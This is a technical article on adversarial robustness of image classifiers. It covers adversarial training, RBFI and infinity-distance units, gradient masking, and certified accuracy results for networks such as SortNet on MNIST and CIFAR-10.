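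The second factor is the probability that the unit assigns to the wrong class under attack. Each example in effect applies its own L1 penalty, with a coefficient close to ε if that probability is near 1, ε/2 if it is 1/2, and ε/100 if it is 1/100. An ordinary L1 penalty has the same coefficient however well the unit classifies the examples.

Since the slope never exceeds 1, the worst-case loss is also at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁. An L1 penalty with λ = ε is therefore always at least as large as the increase in loss an attack can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point and add that the adversarial term won't always shrink. If the model is too simple to classify the examples confidently, adversarial training makes its fit worse.

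The overestimate is larger with several classes, because the penalty counts the worst case for each output separately, while a single perturbation can rarely align with the weights of all the classes. Hidden layers add to the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully on MNIST attacks with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck with over 5% error on the training set. Smaller penalties allowed it to learn but brought no benefit. The values of ε and the penalty aren't strictly comparable, since the penalty adds up the norms of hundreds of units, but the result agrees with de Alfaro's experience of penalising the layer-by-layer bound.

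### Adversarial training of networks

There is no exact formula for a network's worst case, so training has to use attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recalculated as the network changed. The maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When an attack succeeded, the network's average confidence in its wrong answer was still 81.4%. Adversarial training also reduced a larger network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

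They argue that this success requires hidden layers. A linear model can't be constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs, but a network with enough hidden units can.

Training on a weak attack may teach a network little more than how to recognise that attack. De Alfaro trained a ReLU network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 and found that it resisted FGSM at ε = 0.3 but not at ε = 0.1. This is a known failure called label leaking, in which the network learns to link the attack's characteristic pattern to the original image. Training on PGD examples gives more general resistance but takes much longer, because it requires a separate search for every training image.

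### A unit in which one input matters at a time

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond only near a particular point. An RBF network with no hidden layer misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Every deeper RBF network that resisted attacks had a high error rate on its training data.

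De Alfaro describes his report as a long answer to their suggestion that such units might help. His RBFI unit outputs

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²).

Here w is the unit's centre, and each uᵢ is a non-negative scale factor that determines how much input i matters. The "I" stands for the infinity norm. The output is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 as the largest weighted distance uᵢ|xᵢ − wᵢ| increases. A second version of the unit outputs 1 minus the first version's output.

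Suppose the centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the scale factors are (1, 2, 3) and the inputs are (0.9, 0.6, 0.4). The weighted distances are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so the output is exp(−0.4²), or about 0.852. An attacker who can change each input by 0.01 lowers the output most by raising the first input to 0.91, which gives 0.845. Changing the other two as well has no further effect, because their weighted distances stay below the first. In a ReLU unit, the effects of all three changes would add up.

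#### The sensitivity of an RBFI unit

Let d be the largest weighted distance, so the output is exp(−d²). When every input changes by at most ε, the weighted distance of input i changes by at most uᵢε, so d changes by at most ε times the largest scale factor.

The curve exp(−d²) has a slope of size 2d·exp(−d²). This is greatest at d = 1/√2, where it equals √(2/e), or about 0.86. Multiplying the two results gives

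s = √(2/e) × maxᵢ uᵢ.

The unit reaches this value when the input with the largest scale factor is at a weighted distance of 1/√2 and all the others are at the centre. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula.

De Alfaro's equation (6) gives the sensitivity as (2/e) × maxᵢ uᵢ², which is the square of the correct value. We can see the error by changing units. If we double every input value and every centre and halve the scale factors uᵢ, the unit computes the same thing, so a given ε should have half the effect, but equation (6) gives a quarter.

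The mistake probably didn't affect de Alfaro's calculations. With scale factors limited to 3, the correct formula gives a bound of at most 43.85 for a four-layer network, while the printed one can give up to 1,923. He reports 43.72, which suggests that his program used the correct formula.

His formula for ordinary radial units, which measure distance in the L2 norm, is √(2/e)‖u‖₂. This agrees with a direct calculation from the gradient. It grows as √n when the scale factors have a fixed size:

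| Unit, with every weight or scale factor equal to 1 | n = 784 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 784 | 150,528 |
| Sigmoid | 196 | 37,632 |
| Ordinary radial unit | 24 | 333 |
| RBFI unit | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Keeping the weights fixed was unrealistic for ReLU units, because their outputs on ordinary data would grow with n. RBFI units avoid this problem when inputs and centres lie between 0 and 1, because no weighted distance can then exceed the largest scale factor.

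The scale factors still need a limit. De Alfaro capped them at 3 in his main experiments. Raising the cap to 10 made the network less robust, but a small penalty on the sensitivity bound recovered most of the lost robustness. A unit's sensitivity can also be large even if it doesn't grow with the number of inputs. With a cap of 3, changing one input by 0.3 can lower a unit's output from 1 to 0.44.

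### The cost of training RBFI networks

An RBFI unit is hard to train for the same reason that it is robust: its output depends only on the input with the largest weighted distance. The gradient is zero for every other input, so most of the unit's parameters get no training signal. The gradient is also close to zero far from the centre, where the exponential is almost flat.

De Alfaro therefore trained the networks with substitute gradients, which he calls pseudogradients. The units compute their outputs as usual, but backpropagation uses different slopes. For exp(−t), the substitute slope has size 1/√(1 + t) instead of exp(−t). At t = 9, this is 0.32 instead of 0.0001. For the maximum, every input receives some of the gradient, and inputs close to the maximum receive more. A network with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units reached 96.79% accuracy on MNIST with substitute gradients and 86.35%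 with true gradients.

His best RBFI network of this size was 96.96% accurate without an attack, about the same as the sigmoid network and 1.7 percentage points below the ReLU network. At ε = 0.3, it was still 93.27% accurate under iterated FGSM, which had reduced the accuracy of both other networks to almost zero.

### Attacks misled by uninformative gradients

These attacks used the network's true gradients. De Alfaro suspected that such gradients reveal little about where adversarial examples are, and the follow-up report by Agrawal and colleagues tested the same kind of network, now called an MWD network, with attacks that use the substitute gradients:

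| Attack, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy, true gradients | Accuracy, substitute gradients |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.90% | 85.88% |
| Iterated FGSM | 93.27% | 78.92% |
| PGD variant | 92.30% | 90.70% |

The error rate under iterated FGSM more than tripled, from 6.7% to 21.1%, although nothing about the network had changed.

The structure of the network explains why the first attacks were so weak. Each output unit depends locally on one unit in the layer below, and so on down to a single pixel. With ten outputs, the gradient of the loss is non-zero for at most ten of the 784 pixels, unless some weighted distances tie, which the limits on the scale factors and centres make possible. FGSM does not change a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero. Without ties, ten steps of size 0.03 can change the pixels by a total of at most 3, whereas an attack on every pixel could change them by a total of 235. The substitute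 gradient helps both attacks and training because it gives every pixel a direction.

An attack can therefore fail because the network is robust or because the gradient is a bad guide, and the attack's success rate alone doesn't show which. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. The 78.92% is also only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

Agrawal and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using interval propagation to prove that the network keeps an accuracy of over 80% on the test digits against any attack at ε = 0.2. Their abstract gives the figure as above 83%. So the low sensitivity of the units does make the network more robust, though by less than the first attacks suggested.

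Their printed formula for the intervals contains an error. An RBFI unit outputs the smallest of the responses to its individual inputs, but the formula takes the largest. If two inputs have responses of 0.2 and 0.9, the unit outputs 0.2, but the formula gives 0.9 even without a perturbation. The error is probably only in the text, because a program with this error would get the ordinary outputs wrong and could hardly have produced lower bounds close to the accuracy measured under attack.

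#### Misleading gradients in ordinary networks

Gradient masking can occur without a maximum or a flat exponential. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small convolutional network in front of an existing image classifier and trained only the new part, for at most one pass through the data. Every component was differentiable, and the new part had a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. Yet a standard PGD attack with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. An attack that replaced the misleading gradients succeeded almost every time.

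They then combined three such models and picked one at random for each query, which also defeats attacks that don't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, one combination with adversarially trained classifiers kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for that combination. A network that scores well under AutoAttack therefore also needs to be tested with an attack tailored to it.

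### Units that never amplify a perturbation

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, remove the exponential and the scale factors. Their infinity-distance neuron outputs

maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

the infinity-norm distance from the input to a learned centre, plus a bias. If every input changes by at most ε, each distance |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by at most ε, and so does the largest of them. The unit sensitivity is 1 for any number of inputs.

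The same limit holds for a whole network because each layer's outputs, which are the next layer's inputs, change by at most ε. With ReLU units, the corresponding bound grew multiplicatively from layer to layer and reached hundreds of thousands.

This gives each image a guarantee from a single pass through the network. An attacker can lower the highest output and raise the runner-up by at most ε each, so the predicted class can't change if the gap between them is more than 2ε. For example, if the gap is 0.12, the prediction can't change for any ε below 0.06, or about 15 steps of an 8-bit pixel.

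#### Why not limit the weights of ordinary units?

A ReLU unit whose weights have an L1 norm of at most 1 has a sensitivity of at most 1. Limiting every unit this way would stop the growth, but *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limit makes some very simple problems almost impossible to solve robustly.

Suppose a classifier must detect whether any of its n inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1. A unit that weights every input by 1/n has a weighted sum of 0 when all the inputs are 0 and 1/n when a single input is 1. The best threshold is halfway between, at 1/(2n), and an attacker can cross it by changing every input by 1/(2n), which is about 0.0006 with 784 inputs. A classifier that uses the largest input instead can withstand any change below 0.5, because the largest input goes from 0 to 1.

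Zhang and colleagues show that, for this problem and many like it, no network with these weight limits and ordinary activation functions can guarantee a radius above 1/(2n) on every example, however many layers it has. The sensitivity no longer grows with n, but the gap between the classes shrinks instead. An infinity-distance neuron avoids this because it can compute a maximum. If every wᵢ is −c for a large enough c and the bias is also −c, its output is the largest input.

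#### The growth returns during training

Infinity-distance neurons, like RBFI units, are hard to train because only one input at a time affects the output. The 2021 method replaces the infinity norm with a p-norm, which gives every input a gradient, and raises p from 8 to 1,000 during training.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) found that p-norm units make sensitivity grow with the number of inputs again. A layer of these units with n inputs can amplify an infinity-norm perturbation by a factor of n^(1/p). For the paper's six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the combined factor is about 568 at p = 8 and about 1.05 at p = 1,000. Early in training, when p is small, a large gap between the outputs therefore guarantees very little. The original loss function stopped rewarding gaps beyond a fixed threshold, which makes sense only when the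 sensitivity is near 1.

Training started with a loss that has no threshold and gradually shifted to one that rewards guaranteed robustness. Without changing the architecture, this raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly with a guarantee at ε = 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

The networks could in principle do much better. The paper proves that a two-layer infinity-distance network with one hidden unit per training image can classify the whole training set correctly under any perturbation of up to ε, if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. CIFAR-10 and MNIST meet this condition at the usual values of ε. However, such a network just finds the nearest training image, so the theorem doesn't establish how well it would classify new images.

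### Current robust accuracy

Researchers report a network's certified accuracy, the share of test images it provably classifies correctly under every attack within the budget, and its attacked accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack.

The best certified networks for large infinity-norm budgets are based on the infinity-distance network. In SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, each unit shifts its inputs, applies an activation function, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum, using weights with an L1 norm of at most 1. Giving all the weight to the largest absolute value gives the infinity-distance neuron. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) improved SortNet by adding computer-generated images to its training data.

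De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still names SortNet as the best architecture of this type. His own method trains ReLU networks to be easy to verify while imitating an adversarially trained network, the "teacher". The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 are:

| Network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Infinity-distance network with two ordinary layers on top (2021) | 35.42% |
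| Infinity-distance network, improved training (2021) | 40.06% |
| SortNet (2022) | 40.39% |
| SortNet with generated images (2023) | 41.78% |
| ReLU network, De Palma's method (2026) | 35.05% |

The special units do better at this budget, but at ε = 2/255 De Palma's network reaches 64.43% and SortNet 56.94%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the choice of unit makes almost no difference. SortNet reached 93.40%, and a ReLU network trained with interval bounds reached 93.10%. Both are well above the 80% that Agrawal and colleagues proved at the smaller budget of 0.2.

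Adversarial training can improve a network's accuracy under attack, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that it does not guarantee robustness. It only approximates the worst attack on each training image, and researchers can measure the resulting robustness only with known attacks.

De Palma's experiments show how far apart the two measures can be for networks of the same seven-layer design. At ε = 8/255, his adversarially trained teacher and the ReLU network that learned from it had these accuracies:

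| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Network trained for certification | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The teacher's certified accuracy is zero because the verifier, which had up to ten minutes per image, completed no proofs. The teacher's accuracy under the best possible attack could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 42%, while the second network's is probably within a point or so of 36%. Boytsov and colleagues nevertheless call adversarial training arguably the only reliable defence, since attacks designed for a particular network have routinely broken the other defences that lack proofs.
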